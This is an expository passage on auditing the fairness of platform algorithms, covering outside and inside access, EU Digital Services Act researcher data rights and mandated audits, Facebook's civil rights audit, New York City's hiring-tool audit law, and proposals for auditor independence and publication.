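Querying a system from outside is often called *black-box* access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. Auditors can design new tests without understanding how the model works, and they create fewer risks than with stronger access. Outsiders studying Facebook's ads, for example, found large skews without knowing how the software made its predictions.

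But the paper overstates how easy and reliable such tests are. It calls querying an AI system repeatedly straightforward, which is true of a chatbot but not of an ad platform, where each test costs money and competes with other advertisers' ads. It also describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but a company can make a system look fairer under test than in use.

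Logs let auditors compare test results with ordinary use. They could contain each post's score, what the system did with the post, and whether a reviewer later reversed the decision. With these records and reliable labels, an outsider could apply Facebook's own measure and estimate the implied threshold for each group. Logs could also include the posts that Facebook removed, which outsiders can't otherwise study.

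Experiments add evidence about causes. Meta could have measured how much the VRS improved delivery by turning it off for a random sample of housing ads and comparing their audiences with those of other housing ads, though the sampled ads would have gone uncorrected. Platforms routinely run such comparisons, called A/B tests, to decide whether to launch new features. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that researchers have asked for data from these tests.

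Some questions require access to the model itself, called *white-box* access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that this access lets auditors search more effectively for inputs that make a model fail, study its internal workings, and retrain it to see what changes. They also want auditors to know how the company built and tested the system. This knowledge matters for fairness. In the example of the bank that judged applicants only by zip code, anyone with a list of the model's inputs would see that it ignores income and credit history, even though its scores are calibrated.

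The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. White-box access doesn't make outside tests redundant either. An auditor with a perfect copy of Facebook's click-prediction model still couldn't tell who would see a job ad, because that also depends on the other ads in the auction. Imana and colleagues similarly argue that running test ads would strengthen the paid review of the VRS. Guidehouse, for example, received no information on costs, which the researchers could measure by buying ads.

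For most fairness questions about a deployed platform, logs are probably the most valuable addition to outside tests. They record real decisions about real users, and an auditor can learn a lot from them without seeing the model's code. But companies rarely give them to independent researchers voluntarily.

### Researchers' rights under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. Its strictest rules apply to services used by at least 10% of the EU population, or about 45 million people, including Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission can fine the companies that run these services up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, or accept binding commitments to change instead (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, to the services covered by these rules.

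Since 2023, Article 40(12) has required platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data on their platforms. Article 40(4), which took full effect in October 2025, lets researchers request non-public data through a national regulator. Both provisions cover only research on *systemic risks* in the EU. These include discrimination, so a study of biased moderation or job ads should be eligible.

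The Commission first enforced the rule on public data against X, formerly Twitter. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. In May 2024 X had accepted 4.7% of applications. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, analyze a partly redacted copy of the decision. The Commission held that researchers seeking public data need not belong to an institution or live in the EU, and that a platform can't require payment for access. It also held that a platform's terms can't forbid qualifying researchers from *scraping* public data (collecting it automatically from the site).

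That last point is relevant to Facebook's dispute with New York University, in which the company cited its ban on automated data collection. The NYU team probably wouldn't have qualified, because it studied political ads in the United States. A similar project on European elections would have a stronger case, though a platform might argue that ads shown only to particular users are not public.

Meta faces similar accusations, but the Commission has not made a final decision. On 24 October 2025 it made a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. The Commission suspected that burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok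 and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its data access tools to comply.

Independent assessments support part of the Commission's complaint. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) cites work showing that the Meta Content Library, the company's research tool, omits some accounts and types of content. The library also gives researchers different information from what Meta sends to an ordinary user's browser. An auditor who relied on it could mistake a gap in the library for a difference between groups. The law does not clearly define "publicly accessible" data, which leaves platforms some discretion over what to include.

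On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and appeal against removals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, describes the commitments as a way to avoid a fine. The Commission's findings on researchers' access remain unresolved more than a year after it announced them.

Most of the audits described here would need more than public data, which doesn't include removed posts, model scores or the make-up of an ad's audience. Researchers would have to request that data under Article 40(4). National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September, Bruns reported that regulators had not yet approved any, citing a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a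 German social science institute.

The requirements explain part of the delay. Applicants must belong to a research institution, have no commercial interest in the work, meet strict data security standards, and apply separately for each platform. They must also specify the data they need without having seen it, and Bruns describes the catalogues that platforms must provide as "highly superficial".

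One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), the team says it learned on 19 February 2026 that it had failed on five of seven counts, including proof of its independence and data security. Two of its members had taken part in an earlier pilot of the process, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the result. Some of these checks are reasonable for data about private individuals, but they favor well-funded institutions. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which researchers need data to win funding and funding to obtain data.

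Even a successful application would not supply group data that the platform lacks. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles requests for most large platforms, describes the right in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* as access to data "held by" the platform. Researchers could ask Meta for records of removed posts, but if Meta does not know the race of the users who wrote them, the researchers would still have to survey those users or estimate it.

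## Does an outside auditor do better than the company?

An outside auditor usually has more freedom than an employee but sees less of the system. The balance depends largely on who pays. The table compares internal audits with commissioned audits, which the company pays for, and independent ones, which it neither pays for nor controls:

| | Internal | Commissioned | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
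| Access | Potentially everything | Whatever the company supplies under a contract or law | Usually what any user or advertiser can see |
| Expertise | Knows the product, perhaps not the people it affects | Often strong in law or accounting, weaker in machine learning | Often strong in research methods, but has to guess how the system works |
| Speed | Can test before launch | Often once a year, or after a scandal | Months, and only after launch |
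| Choice of question | Management can narrow it | The contract or law sets it | Free, within the limits of the data |
| Freedom to publish | Little | Depends on the contract or law | Wide, but at some legal risk |
| Power to force a change | Strong if management agrees, otherwise none | Recommendations, unless a law adds penalties | Only through publicity, complaints and lawsuits |

Regulators are independent auditors too, but unlike academics and journalists they can demand records and impose penalties.

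### The case for internal audits

A company's own staff can act before anyone is harmed. A Facebook manager noticed the fault in Portal's camera while using a pre-production unit, before any outsider could have bought one. The engineers who checked the Indian election classifier could have corrected it during the campaign, whereas an academic study would have appeared long after the vote. The outside test of job ads in 2021 took months to prepare, and Facebook had already been delivering such ads for years.

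Insiders can also examine versions of a system that the public never sees. If a company builds three models and launches the least fair of them, outsiders can't learn that it had fairer options. And if employees do the analysis, the company doesn't have to give anyone else its users' data.

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, described a thorough internal audit in five stages. First, the auditors establish what a system is for and whom it might harm. Second, they identify and interview the people building it. Third, they collect documents, such as model cards and descriptions of the training data. Fourth, they test the system and rank its possible failures by likelihood and severity. Fifth, they agree on fixes with the engineers or conclude that the company should not release the product. Fairness Flow would cover only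 part of the testing stage.

Management can overrule internal auditors or stop an audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share the company's interests, and presented their method as a complement to outside scrutiny. The employees who studied Instagram's rules for disabling accounts had data that outsiders lack, and could examine the rules while they were still a proposal, but they said managers told them to stop.

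In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection to see what outside auditors would need. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable, because so much depends on who selects the auditor, what the auditor can see, and who has to act on the results.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, draws on a survey of 152 people whose work involved or was relevant to algorithmic audits, and on interviews with ten leaders in the field. It argues that without shared standards, a company's claim that its system was audited is hard to verify. It recommends mandatory independent audits, disclosure of the main findings, and a role for the people a system is most likely to harm. It also calls for a way to evaluate and perhaps accredit auditors, since outsiders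 can be incompetent or biased too.

### Facebook's civil rights audit

Facebook has voluntarily undergone one large outside audit, which ran from May 2018 to July 2020. Civil rights groups and members of Congress had pressed for it. Laura Murphy, a civil rights advocate, led the audit with a team from the law firm Relman Colfax headed by Megan Cacace. Murphy interviewed more than 100 civil rights organizations and used their concerns to choose the subjects, so the people affected had some say in what the audit examined.

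According to Facebook's civil rights audit, the company did not initially commit to publishing any reports, and agreed to do so only under pressure from advocates. Facebook gave the auditors three full-time support staff and part-time help from at least 15 other employees. The audit covered only the United States and the main Facebook app, so the Instagram research that NBC reported later in July 2020 was outside its scope.

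The final report has seven pages on algorithmic bias, much of which is what Facebook told the auditors about itself. The auditors found that Fairness Flow was voluntary, still in a pilot stage and not available to all teams, two years after Kloumann had said that any engineer could use it. They also described a small, voluntary consultation service that Facebook began testing in December 2019. Product teams could take suspected fairness problems to a group of specialists, who had written questions to help the teams spot such problems.

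Murphy and Cacace reviewed Facebook's procedures for algorithms but did not test a model or report an error rate. They wrote that they could not judge whether Facebook's pilots were effective, partly because the pilots were new and partly because the auditors had not had "full access to the full details of these programs". But they did establish how little Facebook used Fairness Flow, which no outsider could have learned by buying ads.

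The auditors wanted Facebook to make fairness guidance mandatory across the company, test existing models regularly, and require training for every team that builds them. Facebook had said that experts disagreed about how to measure bias. The auditors replied that the company could not wait for a consensus "that may never come", because some basic precautions, such as inclusive training data, were already well known. But 16 months after the audit, Meta still described mandatory bias testing as under evaluation.

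The auditors could not force Facebook to act on their findings. In May 2020 they told Facebook that three of President Trump's posts clearly broke its rules, but Facebook left the posts up. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, called the audit "the beginning of the journey, not the end", VentureBeat reported on the day Facebook released the audit.

The audit had some effect. Facebook widened its rules against voter suppression at the auditors' urging, and promised to hire a vice president for civil rights, a post Austin later filled. The report also lists the March 2019 settlement over ad targeting as an achievement, but that followed lawsuits, so it is weaker evidence of what a voluntary audit can achieve.

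A more basic problem is that auditors who rely on a company's goodwill can't request a study they don't know exists. In a November 2021 Washington Post story, the auditors said that Facebook had not shared its research on harm to minorities with them. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesperson, told the newspaper that the research had helped the company understand which kinds of hate speech its technology was failing to detect. That is a good reason to have done the research, but it doesn't explain why Facebook didn't give it to the auditors.

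### New York City's law on hiring tools

A law can stop a company from refusing an audit. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission an annual bias audit of certain automated tools they use for hiring or promotion. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company or the audit's outcome. Employers have to publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

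The main measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible problem. But the city doesn't require any particular ratio, and an employer with a bad result can keep using the tool.

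These audits measure a kind of fairness rather than procedure. Their measure is close to statistical parity, which Bakalar and colleagues rejected for content moderation. It is more useful for access to jobs, since it shows who gets through. But the ratio does not measure whether the tool chooses well, so a tool that picked applicants at random would have a nearly perfect score.

The law's measure also works badly for tools that give applicants a score. Auditors must report the share of each group scoring above the median, although employers often use a much higher cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25, but the published audit would not show this.

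Another weakness is missing data. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, and in 83% of them the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. The auditors leave these people out of the calculation. To see how much that could matter, the researchers worked out the range of possible selection rates for a group:

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Here n is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is the number of those selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The lower limit is the result if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit is the result if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all.

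For example, suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 are women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 30% (45 of 150), if none of the 50 were selected, to 63% (95 of 150), if all were. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.6 or as high as 1.27.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that gave enough information, though they acknowledge that this relies on an extreme assumption about applicants whose group was unknown. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

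Some audits contained almost no evidence about the tool in use. The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors can also use test data if there are too few real cases. At least one audit used randomly generated scores, which would tend to produce similar results for every group whatever the tool did. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

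### Who complied?

Few employers seem to have published anything. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits about five months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can't check that decision. Wright and colleagues could count the employers who had complied but not those who were required to, a result they call "null compliance."

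Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a bad audit result might help someone bring one. Companies with good results therefore have more reason to publish, which could make hiring tools in general look fairer than they are.

In the first reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These results are closer than they look, because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits, each of which contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios were below 0.8, an audit with 20 independent ratios would have a 56% chance of including at least one below 0.8.

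In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city department responsible for the law had enforced it from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The department waited for complaints instead of looking for violations. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department.

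An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports more figures from the review. The department had received two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17. The auditors, who had public money and legal authority, were much better at finding possible violations than a department that relied on the public to report them. Applicants were unlikely to complain much, since most can't tell whether software rejected them or whether the law covers it.

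### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires each of the largest platforms, including Facebook, to have an independent audit every year "at its own expense", in the words of Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). The audit covers all of the platform's main duties under the Act. The auditor must recommend ways to comply if the opinion is not positive, and the platform has to publish the report.

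Meta hired EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms. EY audited five of the eight social media platforms in the first round of DSA audits, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Meta (2024) reported that EY reached conclusions on 54 provisions and found full compliance with over 90% of them, with five partial failures and no complete ones. EY gave no conclusion on another 14 provisions because the European Commission was investigating Meta's compliance with them.

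The five failures had little to do with bias. Meta's ad archive did not explain why it had taken down certain ads. Facebook Dating did not let people turn off recommendations based on their activity. The other three concerned missing details in Meta's reports on content moderation.

The missing conclusions matter more for fairness because they concern Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including discrimination. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that auditors declined to give an opinion on those duties for four platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Meta could accurately say that it had no adverse findings, but EY had not reached a conclusion on the part of the law most relevant to bias.

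The second round, published in late 2025, was not much more informative about Meta. KPMG, which also audits platforms under the Act, compared the reports and found that Facebook and Instagram had received no overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. Nineteen other platforms received negative overall opinions, though only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% a year earlier.

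The auditors withhold opinions because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen, and their industry group recommends this approach. It protects an auditor from contradicting the Commission later, but it removes the second opinion in the cases where regulators already suspect a violation. Albert cites a legal argument that the Act may not permit withholding opinions. The Commission had not formally settled the question when he wrote in December 2025.

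### Checking procedure instead of behavior

Auditors who did give an opinion on systemic risks mostly looked at paperwork. Albert read all nineteen reports from the first round and found that the auditors generally checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. A platform could pass both checks even if its system was biased.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in the audits of four platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. It examined three duties that depend on how algorithms behave. One prohibits platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY accepted users' stated age as the test of certainty, so a child who claimed to be 25 would count as an adult.

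Another duty prohibits using sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation, to target ads. EY noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used, but this doesn't show that Meta's software never infers such characteristics from other behavior. EY also checked whether users could change how Facebook recommends content by confirming that the option existed and was easy to find. The published report does not describe a test of whether choosing it changed what people saw. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were almost identical, although these are different products.

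Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the audit reports, and the confidential ones may describe more thorough tests. KPMG admitted that it could not gather enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's recommendation options had worked throughout the year, and it gave TikTok a negative conclusion. The other platforms' auditors acknowledged no such limits and gave positive conclusions. This contrast is still troubling, because an auditor who wants to keep a client could learn not to admit what it was unable to check.

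Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors use automated accounts that imitate different kinds of users and record what the platform shows them. This is much closer to the paired tests of job ads than to an accounting review. It would reveal how the platform behaves, although the automated accounts may not act like real users.

### Who chooses the auditor?

The Digital Services Act partly protects auditors' independence. A platform can't make the audit fee depend on the result, or hire a firm that has sold it certain related services. But Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) explain in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that a firm that audits a platform's finances can also audit its compliance with the Act, and they ask whether such a firm would hesitate to criticize a valuable client. According to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services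 Act's First Risk Assessments*, many of the auditing firms already had relationships with the platforms.

The platform also writes the first version of the benchmarks for its own audit. If the auditor thinks they need improvement, it normally gives a "positive with comments" conclusion, which is still a pass. Terzis and colleagues worry that auditors and clients will develop the standards together, with little outside influence. In a fairness audit, Meta would be able to propose how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

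X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations and advertising contributed to those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, saying that the law was uncertain and the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, which followed the industry's guidance and gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

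X was free to change auditors, and some other EU rules require companies to do so regularly. Albert has no direct evidence of why X chose BDO. But the sequence would worry any auditor thinking of giving a client bad news. The rule against fees that depend on an audit's result does not help much if the company can base next year's contract on that result.

### Paying auditors differently

One solution is to have someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor. The best evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the firms that measured their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random group of factories. Auditors for this group were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that a second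 team might repeat their measurements. They were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their emissions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment mattered by itself. The random checks may also be harder to copy in fairness audits. A second team can measure the same chimney again, but two honest fairness auditors may choose different labels or definitions and get different answers, so regulators would have to settle the method first. Even so, a central fund would have removed X's power to replace FTI with a firm of its choice, and platforms could still cover the cost through a levy.

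Solarova and colleagues say policymakers have neglected several ideas, including publicly funded audit bodies and mandatory rotation of audit firms. Rotation is the weaker of these two if the platform still chooses the next firm. A public body would avoid that problem, but it would need to recruit people who understand large machine-learning systems, and it could come under political pressure.

Another proposal is to license auditors. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that this could protect auditors' independence, along with rules to stop companies from shopping around for a favorable opinion. A licensing body could, for instance, suspend a firm that passed a tool on the basis of random numbers. But the largest accounting firms might shape the requirements around their own methods, which Terzis and colleagues warn could displace the more inventive tests that academics have developed. A license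 that required experience with financial audits would admit the firms that checked whether a menu existed but exclude most of the researchers who found the skew in Facebook's ads.

### Publication, secrecy and researchers' rights

Publication lets other people judge the auditor's work. Meta posts its European audit reports and its responses to them on its page for regulatory reports. But in New York, Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and found that some employers had replaced the previous year's results at the same web address. They recommend that employers submit each audit to the responsible agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep a permanent public archive. An employer who believed the law did not apply could still fail to submit one, so the agency would also need the power to inspect.

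Companies object that publishing audits exposes them to lawsuits. The New York results suggest this fear is justified, since hiding a bad audit can be cheaper than posting it. Wright and colleagues note that no federal agency has offered employers a *safe harbor*, a promise that an audit they publish won't be used against them. A broad safe harbor would encourage disclosure but could leave victims of discrimination without their best evidence. Limiting it to companies that fix the problem within a set period would reduce that risk.

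The trade-secret objection is easier to answer. Gerchick and colleagues support an arrangement proposed by Casper and colleagues, in which auditors run any test they like through a secure connection without seeing the model's parameters. A similar system could protect privacy by letting the auditor send calculations to run on the company's logs and receive only totals for large groups. The company would still control the machines, so an auditor would need some way to confirm that the logs were complete. Guidehouse had no such check on real users when it reviewed the VRS.

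Independent researchers need protection from the companies they study. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers set up programs for reporting flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who investigate in good faith. The paper is about general-purpose AI, but Facebook's treatment of the NYU researchers shows why the idea would also be useful for ad delivery. The main objection is privacy, because a dishonest researcher could claim the same protection. Conditions such as a ban on collecting private messages and an outside review of the software, like Mozilla's review of the NYU extension, could deal with much of this. Gerchick and colleagues also mention bounties for people who discover bias, like those that software companies pay for security flaws.

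Cost is the remaining objection. Meta said that more than 40 employees spent over 20,000 hours supporting its first European audit, or about ten years of full-time work for one person, not counting EY's time. A small company could not afford this, so there is good reason to limit such audits to the largest platforms. But much of the expense comes from documenting compliance with dozens of duties, not from testing for bias. Imana and colleagues' 36 paired tests of the VRS had a total ad budget of $1,440. That figure excludes salaries and the tests covered a single question, so the two efforts are not directly comparable, but the small budget does suggest that regulators could add tests of real behavior to these audits without making them much more expensive.
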